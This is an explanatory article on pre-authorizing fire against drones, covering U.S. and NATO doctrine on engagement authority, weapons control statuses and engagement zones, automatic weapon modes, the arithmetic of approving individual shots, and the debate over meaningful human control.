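# Advance permission to shoot down drones: engagement zones, weapons control statuses and human control

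## What a counter-drone engagement requires, and why single approvals run out

Advance permission, or pre-authorization, is authority to fire that a commander grants before any particular target appears. It covers a stated area, class of target, period or condition, and a crew that holds it does not need to ask again for each shot. Air defenders worked this way against aircraft long before small drones existed. Drones have made the practice more important because an attacker can now afford to send hundreds of them, and a crew that needs a person's approval for every shot may still be asking when the first ones arrive.

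Advance permission is controversial because the commander decides about targets that nobody has yet seen. Some writers regard the commander's order as full human control over the weapon. Others accept it only within strict limits and under a supervisor who watches as the system fires, and a third group holds that it leaves human control in name only. The argument is mostly about guns, missiles and interceptor drones, though defenders can also jam a drone's radio link or feed it false navigation signals. The stakes become clearer in a single engagement, meaning the use of a weapon against a particular target, from the decision to fire to the result.

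### One engagement, step by step

The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, divides counter-drone work into detecting, identifying, deciding and engaging, and has crews track the drone throughout.

The time available to stop a drone starts running when a crew detects it. Crews use radar, radio receivers, microphones, cameras and their own eyes, and the Army regards no single type of sensor as fully reliable. A small drone returns little radar energy, and terrain and buildings can block it from view. People do much of their useful work on detection before the raid, when they choose where to place the sensors and which directions to cover. During the raid they watch the sky and pass on warnings. In the Army's scheme, a platoon's sighting goes by radio to the company, then the battalion, then the brigade, and the drone keeps flying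 in the meantime.

One sighting gives a location, and successive sightings form a track that shows the crew the object's heading and speed. Software usually links the sightings, while the operator watches for its mistakes, such as taking a flock of birds for a drone or merging two drones into one track.

Identification means working out whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, and there are two ways to do it. Positive identification relies on observations of the aircraft itself, such as its shape, its radio emissions or its reply to the electronic challenge that friendly transponders answer. Procedural identification relies on whether its position, height, heading and timing fit the agreed rules. For example, if the airspace plan reserves a corridor for returning friendly drones between 02:00 and 02:30, a drone there at 02:15 passes as friendly, but the same model at 02:45 does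 not. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), doctrine for all the American services, an aircraft that breaks the rules may count as hostile if it has not been positively identified.

Small drones are hard to identify by either method. Many friendly ones carry no transponder, and both sides may fly the same commercial model, so even a clear view of the aircraft may not show whose it is. The U.S. Army prefers positive identification but expects units to combine the two. The person identifying the drone has to weigh evidence that may conflict, which takes time.

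Some systems, such as the Patriot missile battery, can also classify tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider this useful when the sky is crowded, but list mistaken identity and fire on civilians among its risks. They also allow the commander to accept less certain identification, and a greater risk of hitting friendly forces, because this may be necessary to stop every attacker when many arrive at the same time. A mass raid can therefore leave less time for each decision and weaker evidence to base it on.

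The Army manual divides the decision to engage into two: whether to engage at all, and by what means. The first belongs to whoever holds engagement authority, the power to decide that a crew may fire on a given air target. Joint doctrine separates this from commit authority, which lets a commander order a unit to prepare, for instance by having a battery track and target an aircraft, but not to shoot. The holder of engagement authority has to consider what lies behind the drone, where the wreckage will fall, and whether the target is worth a scarce missile. If that officer is two levels up, the crew also needs time to call for a decision. A unit can save that time by delegating the authority to a lower level, but the Army manual warns that friendly drones may then be shot down by mistake.

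Then the crew fires. A soldier with a rifle or machine gun has to judge how far ahead of the drone to aim, while the operator of a guided weapon has little to do beyond releasing it. The last step is assessment, in which a person or sensor establishes whether the drone is down. The Army has other weapons keep tracking it in case the first shot missed. A drone that survives rejoins the targets waiting to be engaged, and it is now closer.

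### In the loop and on the loop

With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human "on the loop", the system engages unless a supervisor stops it, and the supervisor may have very little time to do so. Joint doctrine comes close to the second arrangement when it allows automated aids to pair sensors with weapons while operators "manage by exception", though it still expects those operators to stay alert and use their judgment.

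In ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office acknowledged that American counter-drone forces had no authority to take the human out of the loop. The article also raised the possibility that defeating a swarm might one day require faster decisions than one person can make.

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that approving every engagement requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. His evidence comes mainly from attack drones near the front, where jamming cuts the link between pilot and aircraft. Jamming is less of a problem for an air defense crew, which often sits beside its weapon or is connected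 to it by cable. His points about time and attention also apply to air defense.

Neither phrase establishes whether the person has any real control. The term for that concern is meaningful human control. It stands for the demand that people keep real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. Article 36, a British non-governmental organization, brought the term into the debate in 2013 when it urged states to require such control over individual attacks by autonomous weapons, and diplomats took it up in the United Nations talks on those weapons in Geneva. Governments and scholars have disputed what makes control real since 2013. An operator who approves every prompt without time to look at the screen is in the loop by definition but may not control anything. That depends heavily on how many seconds the operator has for each target.

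### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a drone flies at 50 meters per second, or about 97 knots. That is slightly slower than the 101 to 250 knots the U.S. Army lists for the Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia has used in large numbers. Sensors detect the drone 10 kilometers out, and the last useful shot comes when it is 1 kilometer away. It covers those 9 kilometers in 180 seconds. If each approval takes 15 seconds, one operator can approve shots at 12 drones that arrive together. Forty drones would require four operators, or one operator who spends 4.5 seconds on each.

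In general, the number of drones that one operator can clear is

N = (D − d) / (v × a)

where D is the distance at detection, d the distance of the last useful shot, v the drone's speed and a the time for one approval. N rounds down to a whole number. Dividing the number of drones by N, and rounding up, gives the number of operators.

This calculation is optimistic. It starts the approvals at the moment of detection, although the crew still has to track and identify each drone, and it assumes that the operators divide the targets without duplicating work and that every shot hits. If one first shot in four misses and each second shot needs its own approval, forty drones take fifty approvals and the crew needs a fifth operator. The 15 seconds per approval is also an assumption. An operator who can decide responsibly in five seconds would approve shots at 36 drones in the same window.

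| Illustrative case | Time available | Drones one operator clears | Operators for 40 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 180 s | 12 | 4 |
| Tracking and identification use the first 60 s | 120 s | 8 | 5 |
| Detection at 19 km | 360 s | 24 | 2 |
| Speed of 250 knots (129 m/s) | 70 s | 4 | 10 |
| Forty drones arrive evenly over 7 minutes | 600 s | 40 | 1 |
| One approval covers a group of five | 180 s | 60 | 1 |

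Warning time and speed change the result proportionally. But if the drones arrive more than 15 seconds apart, one operator never falls behind, however many there are. At ten-second intervals, the operator loses five seconds on each drone and first runs out of time on the thirty-fifth. An attacker trying to outpace the operator's approvals therefore does better to send drones close together than to add more at long intervals.

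Grouping saves the most time, but the operator then approves a group rather than each aircraft in it. An operator who approves a group of five in 15 seconds has looked at the group, and perhaps at one of the five. Joint doctrine already has two ways to group aircraft. Formation tracking uses one track for several aircraft that hold a steady position relative to one another. Formation assessment goes further and extends the identity of one aircraft to others that appear to be flying with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and acknowledge that it raises the risk both of firing on friendly aircraft and of sparing enemy ones.

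A defense can run short of firing time and interceptors as well as approvals. Air defenders call it saturation when an attack brings more targets in a given time than the defense can process or engage. A battery that needs 20 seconds to shoot at each target can engage only nine drones in 180 seconds, however quickly each shot is approved. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that insufficient scale and urgency had held back the Pentagon's counter-drone programs. Advance permission helps when weapons are ready and approval is late, but it does not fix a shortage of interceptors.

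### How many drones reach one crew

Ukraine and Russia have each reported facing more than 1,000 drones in a single barrage. Shepparton News' *Russia attacks Ukraine with record number of drones* gives the Ukrainian air force's count of 728 attack and decoy drones in a 2025 attack, a record at the time. The record had risen to 948 in 24 hours by 24 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026), and Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push* reported a later barrage of more than 1,400. Russia's defense ministry reported shooting down 1,336 Ukrainian drones overnight into 16 November 2026, up from its previous high of 1,254 on 29 October, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*. These are the belligerents'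 own figures.

Such totals are a poor measure of the load on a crew. Of the 948 drones in March, Russia launched 556 between 09:00 and 18:00, an average of one every 58 seconds across the whole of Ukraine. If they had come evenly, one operator approving every engagement in the country at 15 seconds each would have been idle for most of that time. A real crew sees far fewer drones, but several may arrive at once.

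The load is much lower when counted for a single city. Moscow's mayor said around 600 drones were sent toward the city in the November raid and defenders downed 191 on approach, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). In the raid of 3 December, Russia claimed 918 drones over more than 20 regions, with 66 near Moscow and just over 70 in the Rostov region, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine hits Russia with hundreds of drones* (2026). Under the example's assumptions, 191 drones would need 16 operators if they all arrived at once, but only one if they arrived evenly over 45 minutes. The mayor gave no arrival times, and many crews divide the work of defending a capital, so the load on any one crew is somewhere below these numbers.

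Reports from the Gulf come closer to showing what a single site faces. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran retaliated across the region. The United Arab Emirates had detected 812 drones by 3 March, 57 of which came down inside the country, according to Janes (2026). Attacks on individual targets were much smaller. On 12 March, Saudi Arabia's Shaybah oil field faced waves of one, two, four and seven drones, according to the Long War Journal, while the largest wave that day in the kingdom's Eastern Province numbered 18. At 15 seconds per drone, one operator could clear a wave of seven in 105 seconds. If all 18 drones in the largest wave flew at one site, clearing them would take two operators, or one operator spending ten seconds on each drone.

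However, even two drones can be too many for single approvals. Under the formula, a crew that first sees a pair at 2 kilometers has 20 seconds, enough for only one approval. Aletihad's *Kuwait Defence Ministry intercepts two hostile drones targeting Ahmad Al-Jaber Air Base* (2026) reported damage near the base on a day when Kuwait detected only seven drones in all. The report does not give the cause, which may have had nothing to do with the rate of approvals.

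Faster drones also make it harder to approve each engagement individually. Of the 158 drones that Russia sent at Ukraine on the night of 15 to 16 November, 77 had jet engines, according to ABC News. Defenders stopped 131, and the air force recorded impacts at 19 locations, which suggests that few places took more than one or two hits. But a crew has to decide about every drone that approaches, including those that are stopped.

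On these numbers, a person could approve each shot in more raids than the headlines suggest. Single approvals fail when drones arrive close together, fly fast or are detected late, and an attacker can cause all three. Armies do not usually publish how many drones reached each battery each minute, so outsiders cannot tell how often single approvals fail.

A crew in that position can add operators, spend less time on each drone, or let one approval cover more drones. The third option has no natural limit. One approval can cover five drones in formation, or every drone that enters a certain block of sky before dawn. In the second case, the approval has become advance permission, given by someone who has seen none of the targets. This raises the question of whether, when a person cannot decide on each shot, that earlier decision can take its place.

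## How permission to fire is given in advance

American commanders make that earlier decision through several orders. One names the officer or crew who may decide to fire on a target. Another sets how sure a crew must be about what the target is. Others set whether the crew has to ask before each shot and which part of the sky the orders apply to. A crew has to combine all of these to know whether it may shoot at a particular drone.

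The rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and how troops may use force, set the outer limit on permission to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to anticipate changes to these rules, so that the right headquarters can approve them early and have them take effect at a particular time or in a particular circumstance. They also want planners to arrange "automatic permissions" and rehearsed responses, because no one commander can control every unit's detailed actions in an air battle.

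American units always keep the right to defend themselves against an attack, whether or not they have advance permission to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff extend that right to defending other U.S. forces nearby and anyone else named in the rules for the mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), which is advisory and lacks the authority of doctrine, says self-defense may or may not cover the defense of others and refers crews to the operation's special instructions. A gun crew can therefore shoot at a drone diving on its own position whatever its other orders are, but it may need permission to shoot at one diving on a nearby civilian power station.

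### Who holds engagement authority

Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation. That officer normally delegates it to the area air defense commander, who runs the defense of the theater's airspace. It can then be delegated to a regional or sector commander, to a battalion's fire direction center, or to a single fire unit, such as one gun or launcher and its crew.

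The level of command that holds authority to fire can differ by type of target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the lowest-level short-range units have authority to engage drones and cruise missiles, and surface-to-air missile units have authority to engage ballistic missiles. Authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or someone higher. Only the President can originate the authority to fire the ground-based interceptors that protect the United States from ballistic missiles.

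This pattern exists largely because a short-range crew may not have time to call the sector. The consequences of firing also matter. An unidentified aircraft with people on board might be an airliner, and shooting down even a genuine enemy can widen a conflict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say a joint force commander may delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority, to prevent a junior headquarters from escalating a conflict by accident.

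When authority is delegated, the area air defense commander also has to specify the limits within which lower levels may decide, and a control center that can still manage the battle should keep the authority. Delegation under these conditions is a response to an overloaded or fast-moving fight. For drones, though, the example gives the authority to the lowest level from the start.

The crew at the lowest level may have full authority to fire on drones, but it usually has the poorest picture of friendly aircraft and may have no current list of its own side's drones. According to the U.S. Army, some brigades and battalions lack the system that manages the air picture, and smaller units without an air defense cell have to rely on products that higher headquarters share with them. Crews will also have more friendly drones to keep track of. Braszko and Marvel (2025), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft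 System Airspace Management and Control*, a handbook for Army leaders, expect each maneuver brigade to fly hundreds of its own drones soon.

Identification authority, which commanders delegate separately, is the power to label an unknown track as friendly, hostile or neutral. It does not include permission to shoot. But a crew with orders to fire only on hostile targets may fire once the track is labelled hostile, so the person who classifies it can in practice decide whether the crew may fire.

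### The three weapons control statuses

A weapons control status is an order stating the conditions for firing. It covers everything from surface-to-air missiles to rifles. American forces use three such statuses.

| Status | Target identified as friendly | Target not identified | Target identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | No fire | Only in self-defense or on a higher order | Only in self-defense or on a higher order |
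| Weapons tight | No fire | Only in self-defense or on a higher order | Fire allowed |
| Weapons free | No fire | Fire allowed | Fire allowed |

Weapons tight is the normal status. Moving from tight to free changes only the treatment of unidentified aircraft, which may be most of the aircraft in a raid by small drones. Under weapons tight, a crew that cannot identify an object has to leave it alone or find out more, whereas under weapons free the crew may fire at it.

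The area air defense commander sets the weapons control statuses and can let subordinates do so. Statuses can differ by weapon, area and time. The U.S. Army also varies them by type of aircraft, so a brigade's air defense staff may issue one status for airplanes, another for helicopters and another for drones. An order might put machine guns at weapons free against drones west of a river until midnight, keep them at weapons tight against drones elsewhere, and hold all fire at crewed aircraft. The Army has since replaced the 2023 manual that describes the drone statuses. Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025) announced a new edition in May 2025, and the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* mentions work on a revision, so the procedures around the statuses may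 have changed.

Missiles fall partly outside this scheme. Under joint doctrine, a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it under weapons tight or weapons free, regardless of whose it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want rules of engagement that normally allow immediate fire on cruise and ballistic missiles once a sensor detects them, because such missiles have distinctive flight profiles and leave little time to respond. They make no such general statement about drones, which can fly like many harmless things.

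The line between weapons tight and weapons free is less firm than it appears in the table, because "identified as hostile" depends on the identification rules. Suppose the airspace plan treats every drone outside an approved route as hostile unless someone has positively identified it. A crew at weapons tight may then shoot at an unknown drone because of where it is. An outsider therefore has to read both the weapons control status and the identification rules to know how freely a unit may fire.

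Under weapons free, crews may fire on any target not positively identified as friendly. Read literally, this may allow them to fire on a friendly drone that has no transponder, even if it is exactly where the airspace plan puts it. Such a drone needs other protection, usually a route or block of airspace in which crews must hold their fire.

NATO uses the same three terms with nearly the same meanings, so an American and a Polish battery can pass a status between them without translation. But two neighboring batteries at weapons free might still have different rules about what they may shoot at. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell American commanders in a coalition to follow the multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified, but warn that members may join with national restrictions that bar them from some kinds of operation. Agreeing on common rules of engagement with every government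 can take a long time, and the local commander of an allied force may have no power to agree to them.

### Asking first, or not

A weapons control status defines which targets are eligible. The mode of control determines whether a crew must still ask before firing on one.

Under centralized control, a fire unit must request permission from a higher level for each track. This lowers the risk of hitting friendly aircraft, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as the normal arrangement for engaging aircraft. It breaks down when targets arrive faster than officers can answer requests. Under decentralized control, the higher level watches and steps in only to spread fire across the targets, stop two units from shooting at the same one, or protect a friendly aircraft. Otherwise, units fire under the weapons control status and rules they already have.

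Weapons free under centralized control is a weaker permission than it sounds, because the crew still has to ask before firing. The permission takes full effect only when the status is loose, control is decentralized and the crew holds engagement authority. Commanders can withhold any one of the three. A commander who wants to save time without giving up much control might keep the status at tight and give the crew engagement authority. The crew would then not have to call headquarters but would still have to establish that the drone is hostile.

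In the third mode, which air defense calls "autonomous operations", a fire unit has lost all contact with its headquarters by voice, data link and text chat. The term does not refer to machines choosing targets. The unit's commander takes full responsibility for its fire and works from the rules of engagement, weapons control status and directives received before contact was lost.

A stated end time is important because a crew may lose contact with its commanders after it receives permission to fire. A crew told "weapons free until 23:45" still knows when to stop, but if the order was only "weapons free", the permission has no time limit and an officer who wants to withdraw it cannot reach the crew. Under joint doctrine, airspace plans should provide for lost contact, including procedures for switching engagement zones on and off when communications are poor.

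### Warnings and direct orders

Air defense warnings tell the same crews how likely an attack is, but do not give them permission to fire. White means an attack is improbable, yellow probable, and red imminent or in progress. Regional and sector commanders may raise the level for their own area above the one the area commander has set, but may not lower it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that a change of warning should not automatically bring a particular action. When the warning turns red, a commander should *consider* a different weapons control status, along with such things as the readiness of the weapons and the position of units. A crew at weapons tight stays at that status under a red warning unless the status itself is changed.

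A planner can link the warning level to the weapons control status, for instance by specifying that a weapons-free period begins when there is a red warning and a certain number of approaching tracks. The link is then part of a plan that has its own conditions and that an identifiable officer has approved.

Fire control orders apply to particular targets or moments. "Engage" directs or authorizes a unit to fire on a designated target, and is how a headquarters can order a shot under weapons hold. "Cease engagement" orders the unit to stop its firing sequence against that target, though the unit may keep tracking it and a missile already in the air may continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is the emergency order to stop firing. The crew must also keep missiles in flight from reaching their targets, if the equipment allows it. "Hold fire" could be confused with "weapons hold", which sets a standing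 condition.

These orders let a person reverse an advance permission case by case. They work only if someone notices the mistake and the order reaches the crew in time. After launch, there is one more chance to stop the engagement if a missile has a long flight, but practically none with a machine gun.

### Zones that assign the work and zones that loosen the rule

Most zones on air defense maps grant no extra permission to fire. An engagement zone is airspace of defined dimensions in which one kind of weapon is normally responsible for engaging threats. The Joint Chiefs of Staff classify these zones by weapon. Surface-to-air missiles are responsible for missile engagement zones, which are subdivided for high-altitude, low-altitude and short-range systems, and fighters are responsible for fighter engagement zones. A joint engagement zone lets missiles and fighters operate together in the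 same airspace, and commanders should use one only if they trust their shared picture of the sky enough to avoid hitting their own fighters with missiles. At sea, the zone usually moves with the ship it protects.

An engagement zone determines who is responsible for engaging a target. This keeps two weapons from firing at the same aircraft and lets pilots know which areas to avoid. At weapons tight, a missile battery must still identify a target as hostile before firing, even inside its own engagement zone. The air defense plan and its instructions separately state which targets the battery may engage there and with which weapons.

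A weapons-free zone changes the rule for when crews may fire. Inside a defined volume of airspace, they may shoot at anything not positively identified as friendly, while the surrounding airspace stays at weapons tight or weapons hold. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a zone around important government infrastructure. An engagement zone can have the same outline on a map, but it determines which crew would deal with an aircraft that proved hostile, whereas in a weapons-free zone the aircraft's own crew has to prove that it is friendly.

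The U.S. Air Force describes a base defense zone as an air defense zone around an air base, no larger than the reach of the short-range weapons that defend the base, with fixed procedures for entry, exit and identification. Pilots can see from the zone where those weapons can hit them, but the zone does not set a weapons control status. An unidentified aircraft that ignores the entry procedures may still count as hostile under procedural identification. How much weight a violation carries depends on the identification criteria the joint force commander has approved.

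In the Air Force's example, the base commander receives authority to use the base's own weapons inside the zone through the airspace control order, the published directive that sets out the zones and routes in force. This authority does not come automatically with the post. The base defense operations center then directs the fire. Air Force security police had an earlier version of this role from 1984 to 1996, when they were trained and equipped to fire Stinger missiles in defense of air bases in South Korea.

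In the United States, by contrast, closing airspace does not in itself permit guards to shoot. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs the country's civil airspace, closed the air above the Navy's ballistic missile submarine bases at Bangor, Washington, in 2005 and Kings Bay, Georgia, in 2006. The U.S. Air Force compares these prohibited areas to a base defense zone. They reduce low overflights and make suspicious aircraft easier to pick out, and an incursion alerts the guards. Whether the guards may then shoot depends on the standing rules for the use of force or on federal law, together with guidance issued in December 2025. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, that guidance leaves commanders on the ground the discretion to defend their airspace.

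All of these volumes have invisible boundaries, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that crews who aim by eye often have no ready way to tell where they run. The Joint Chiefs advise planners to keep friendly air corridors out of the range of such weapons whenever possible. That is not possible near a runway, because friendly aircraft have to descend within range of the guns that protect it.

### Automatic modes as permission

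Some weapons can carry out an engagement without a command for each target. Joint doctrine describes this as a capability of certain systems for crowded skies and very fast-moving situations, and it holds them to the same rules, weapons control statuses and fire control orders as other systems. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons adds further requirements. A person must therefore hold the permission to fire and enter it into the system, because the autonomous mode does not itself grant permission.

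Phalanx, a radar-directed 20 mm gun, is the last line of defense against missiles on many warships. In automatic mode it searches for and tracks objects, identifies threats by features such as speed and course, fires, and checks the result. The crew gives permission to fire when it enables that mode. Later versions add an infrared camera, which lets an operator look at a slower target before firing.

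On land, the U.S. Army has used a trailer-mounted version to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. Because friendly aircraft also fly over a base, an operator there normally gives the final consent to fire, mainly to check that none of them is in the way. This puts a person in the loop, whereas the same gun at sea can work with a person on the loop.

Patriot, the Army's long-range missile battery, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator orders each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages eligible targets unless the operator intervenes. A crew can use different modes for ballistic missiles and aircraft. Automatic track classification is a separate function, and errors in it can mislead even an operator who approves every shot. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

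Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, comes closest to a written permission in code. Its crews prepare conditional rules, which sailors also call doctrine, based on factors such as a track's identity, speed, height, bearing and distance. Depending on the setting, a track that meets the conditions triggers either a recommendation for a person to act on or a launch without further command. An officer can read the rule beforehand, argue about it and switch it off.

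In each case someone has to translate an order into quantities that the machine can measure. The place becomes a set of bearings, ranges and heights. The period becomes the time between switching the mode on and switching it off. The class of target is harder to translate, because an order can refer to "drones" while a radar measures speed, size and course. A helicopter or a light airplane may fall inside limits that the weapon's crew meant for drones. The machine may treat any aircraft that sends no coded reply as "not positively identified as friendly", although many friendly drones cannot send one.

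American forces generally pass weapons control statuses by voice and text chat, not over the data links that connect their systems. When a commander withdraws a weapons-free order, a gun in automatic mode stays in that mode until its operator changes the setting.

### One night at an air base

As an example of how these orders fit together, a hypothetical air base has a base defense zone with a radius of 6 kilometers, two machine-gun crews, and one radar-directed gun that can fire automatically. Aircraft return to the base through a corridor from the east.

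By the afternoon, the area air defense commander has delegated engagement authority over drones to the base commander through the airspace control order, and has left authority over crewed aircraft with the sector commander. The base commander can also change the weapons control status for drones inside the zone, within limits. The default for the night is weapons tight for drones and weapons hold for crewed aircraft. The eastern corridor is at weapons hold for everything.

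The base commander then writes an advance permission. If the warning is red and more than a dozen unidentified drones come within 15 kilometers, the duty officer in the base defense operations center may declare weapons free against drones. That status will apply for 30 minutes in the western half of the zone, between 50 and 1,000 meters up. The sector commander agrees to the permission. Soldiers drive stakes into the ground beside each machine gun to show the gunners how far they may swing it toward the corridor.

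At 21:40 a gun crew sees a small quadcopter near the northern fence, and nobody knows whose it is. The crew is at weapons tight, so it may aim and report but may not fire unless the drone attacks it. The radar-directed gun is in its manual setting, so it can track the quadcopter but will not fire without an operator's command. The duty officer makes some calls and learns that a maintenance team has flown its inspection drone too far. Under weapons free, the crew could have shot the drone down without breaking any order.

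**23:05.** The sector commander raises the warning to red. The crews go to their guns, and their permission to fire stays as it was.

**23:14.** Radar shows 30 slow tracks at 15 kilometers, approaching from the west at 50 meters per second. They will be within a kilometer of the base in 280 seconds. At 15 seconds per approval, the duty officer could approve shots at 18 of them in that time. Both conditions for the declaration have been met, but the plan leaves the declaration to a person. The duty officer first checks that the base's own patrol drones are out of the western volume. One is still there, and it lands.

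At 23:15 the duty officer declares weapons free in the west until 23:45, and each crew repeats the order and the end time. A machine-gun crew may now fire, without asking, at any drone in that airspace that it has not positively identified as friendly. The operator of the radar-directed gun enters the boundaries, sets speed and size limits meant to pick out drones, and switches to automatic. The gun may then fire at any track within those settings, while the operator watches the screen and can stop it.

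**23:21.** Two fighters return through the corridor, one with a transponder that is no longer responding. No crew may fire on them, because the corridor is at weapons hold and only the sector commander can authorize fire on crewed aircraft. The operator has also blocked the automatic gun from firing in that direction.

**23:26.** One drone has flown around the base and enters the corridor from the east. The crews can see it coming but may not fire on it without approval. The duty officer, who holds the base commander's authority over drones for the night, confirms that the fighters have landed and that the next aircraft is eight minutes away. The officer then orders one machine gun crew to engage that drone only. This is an ordinary approval for a single engagement, given while advance permission is in force a few kilometers to the west.

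At 23:29 the other gun crew's radio, its only link, fails. The crew is now in autonomous operation, so its sergeant takes responsibility for its fire and continues under the last order, which expires at 23:45 by the sergeant's own watch.

**23:33.** An ambulance helicopter that is missing from the night's plan approaches from the west at 150 meters. The weapons-free order covers only drones, so it doesn't allow anyone to fire on the helicopter. But the automatic gun has no setting for "drone", and the helicopter's speed falls within the limits its operator chose. The duty officer calls "hold fire", and the operator takes the gun out of automatic mode. The crew without a radio does not hear the call, but it recognizes the helicopter by its shape and does not fire, because its order never covered crewed aircraft.

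**23:37.** Only a few stragglers remain on the radar, and the duty officer revokes weapons free eight minutes early. The crew with a working radio confirms that it is back at weapons tight, so it may again fire only at drones identified as hostile. The operator leaves the automatic gun in manual. A driver sets out to tell the crew without a radio, which has not heard the order and may still shoot at any unknown drone in the west until 23:45. The duty officer keeps the patrol drones on the ground until the driver reports back.

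## The case that the commander's order is the human control

In the air base example, nobody approved the automatic gun's shots individually, but several people had already decided what it could fire at. On one view of advance permission, those decisions are the human control over the gun, and approving each shot would add little.

### Control along the whole chain

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose and attack targets, set out the argument in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC itself wants tighter limits on such weapons. Ekelhof drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and on her observations of exercises and war games.

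Her main example is an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound on a night of heavy cloud and rain. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended bomb and the aim points. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already checked the target. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies within range. A computer indicates when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite signals. The pilot will probably never see the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

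Ekelhof concludes that people controlled the attack in this routine mission by a crewed aircraft, but mostly earlier and elsewhere. The mission would barely count as controlled if control depended on what the person at the trigger knows and decides. In what she calls distributed control, different people set the objectives, approve the target, estimate civilian harm and impose restrictions, some of them before anyone has chosen a weapon. She would therefore ask whether the military organization controls the critical decisions, and she warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of current practice could weaken existing law.

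Other writers look beyond the operator. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* describes a strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public then argues about the operator. The article holds that the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who allowed it into that area also had a share of the control. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law traces this broader view of control to Richard Moyes of Article 36, whose first account of meaningful human control did not require physical control of the weapon. The essay treats human control as all the structures people create to manage war, and it would still prohibit an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with those structures.

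The F-16 example fits air defense only in part, because someone had examined and approved that particular compound. An officer who declares weapons free approves a description of targets, and perhaps nobody has looked at the object that matches it. Ekelhof accepts that a pilot's role may be very different when targets appear at short notice, but she maintains that control is distributed then too. Her research is good evidence that people far from the trigger can have real control. Whether they do in a given air defense plan depends on what they knew and decided.

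### A calm decision or a hurried one

The commander has more time to decide than the operator. In the earlier calculation, one operator facing forty drones had 4.5 seconds for each. A commander who plans the night's zones in the afternoon may have several hours, a legal adviser, a map of the villages under the flight path and a list of friendly flights.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that training can speed up rule-of-thumb reactions to a point, but that nothing can speed up deliberation. If responsible use of force requires deliberation and the fight leaves no time for it, people have to deliberate beforehand. Michael Carey, in his article for the Lieber Institute, thinks approvals given in seconds often amount to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

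The commander can know that a hospital lies under the western approach, that the base could survive two hits but not ten, and that no friendly patrol is due after 22:00. An operator could not work out any of this in 4.5 seconds. However, the operator can see the track on the screen, and an infrared image may show a helicopter where the plan expected a drone. The commander is better placed to decide how much risk to accept and where, but nobody can decide whether a particular object is a drone until it appears.

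The argument is therefore most convincing when the circumstances make each target's identity nearly certain in advance, as in a night raid with dozens of slow tracks approaching from enemy territory through airspace closed to all other traffic. It is weaker over a city where police, news and delivery drones may be in the air, because a commander planning hours ahead can't know which tracks will be hostile.

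### What the order would have to contain

An order to "shoot the drones" takes no more thought than pressing a button. Devitt and Carey each propose a more demanding order, which requires the commander to make and record specific decisions.

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, bases her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Her military equivalent, the advance control directive, sets out what an autonomous system may do while people are out of contact or too slow to intervene.

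Before signing an order, the commander would work through simulated operations with lawyers, engineers and people who know the mission. For a fast weapon, the simulation would run slower than real time so the team could examine each step the system would take in a fraction of a second. The team would then set the conditions that trigger an action and the limits on it.

The finished document would describe the system's abilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it assumes, and the missions it may carry out. It would state the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who answers for which functions, including those the manufacturer designed, and what records the system must keep for later review. Devitt also wants the planning to cover what the system will not do. She mentions perimeter defense against drones as one job a commander might prepare such a directive for. The signer would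 need to know the system intimately, and the more senior commander would have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility.

A signature alone wouldn't make the commander responsible. Devitt borrows the requirement of informed consent from medicine, where misleading or incomplete information can undermine a patient's decision. On her account, a commander who receives only the facts that suit someone else's agenda cannot bear moral responsibility for the result. If staff left a refugee camp off the briefing map to get weapons free approved quickly, they would defeat the purpose of requiring the commander's approval.

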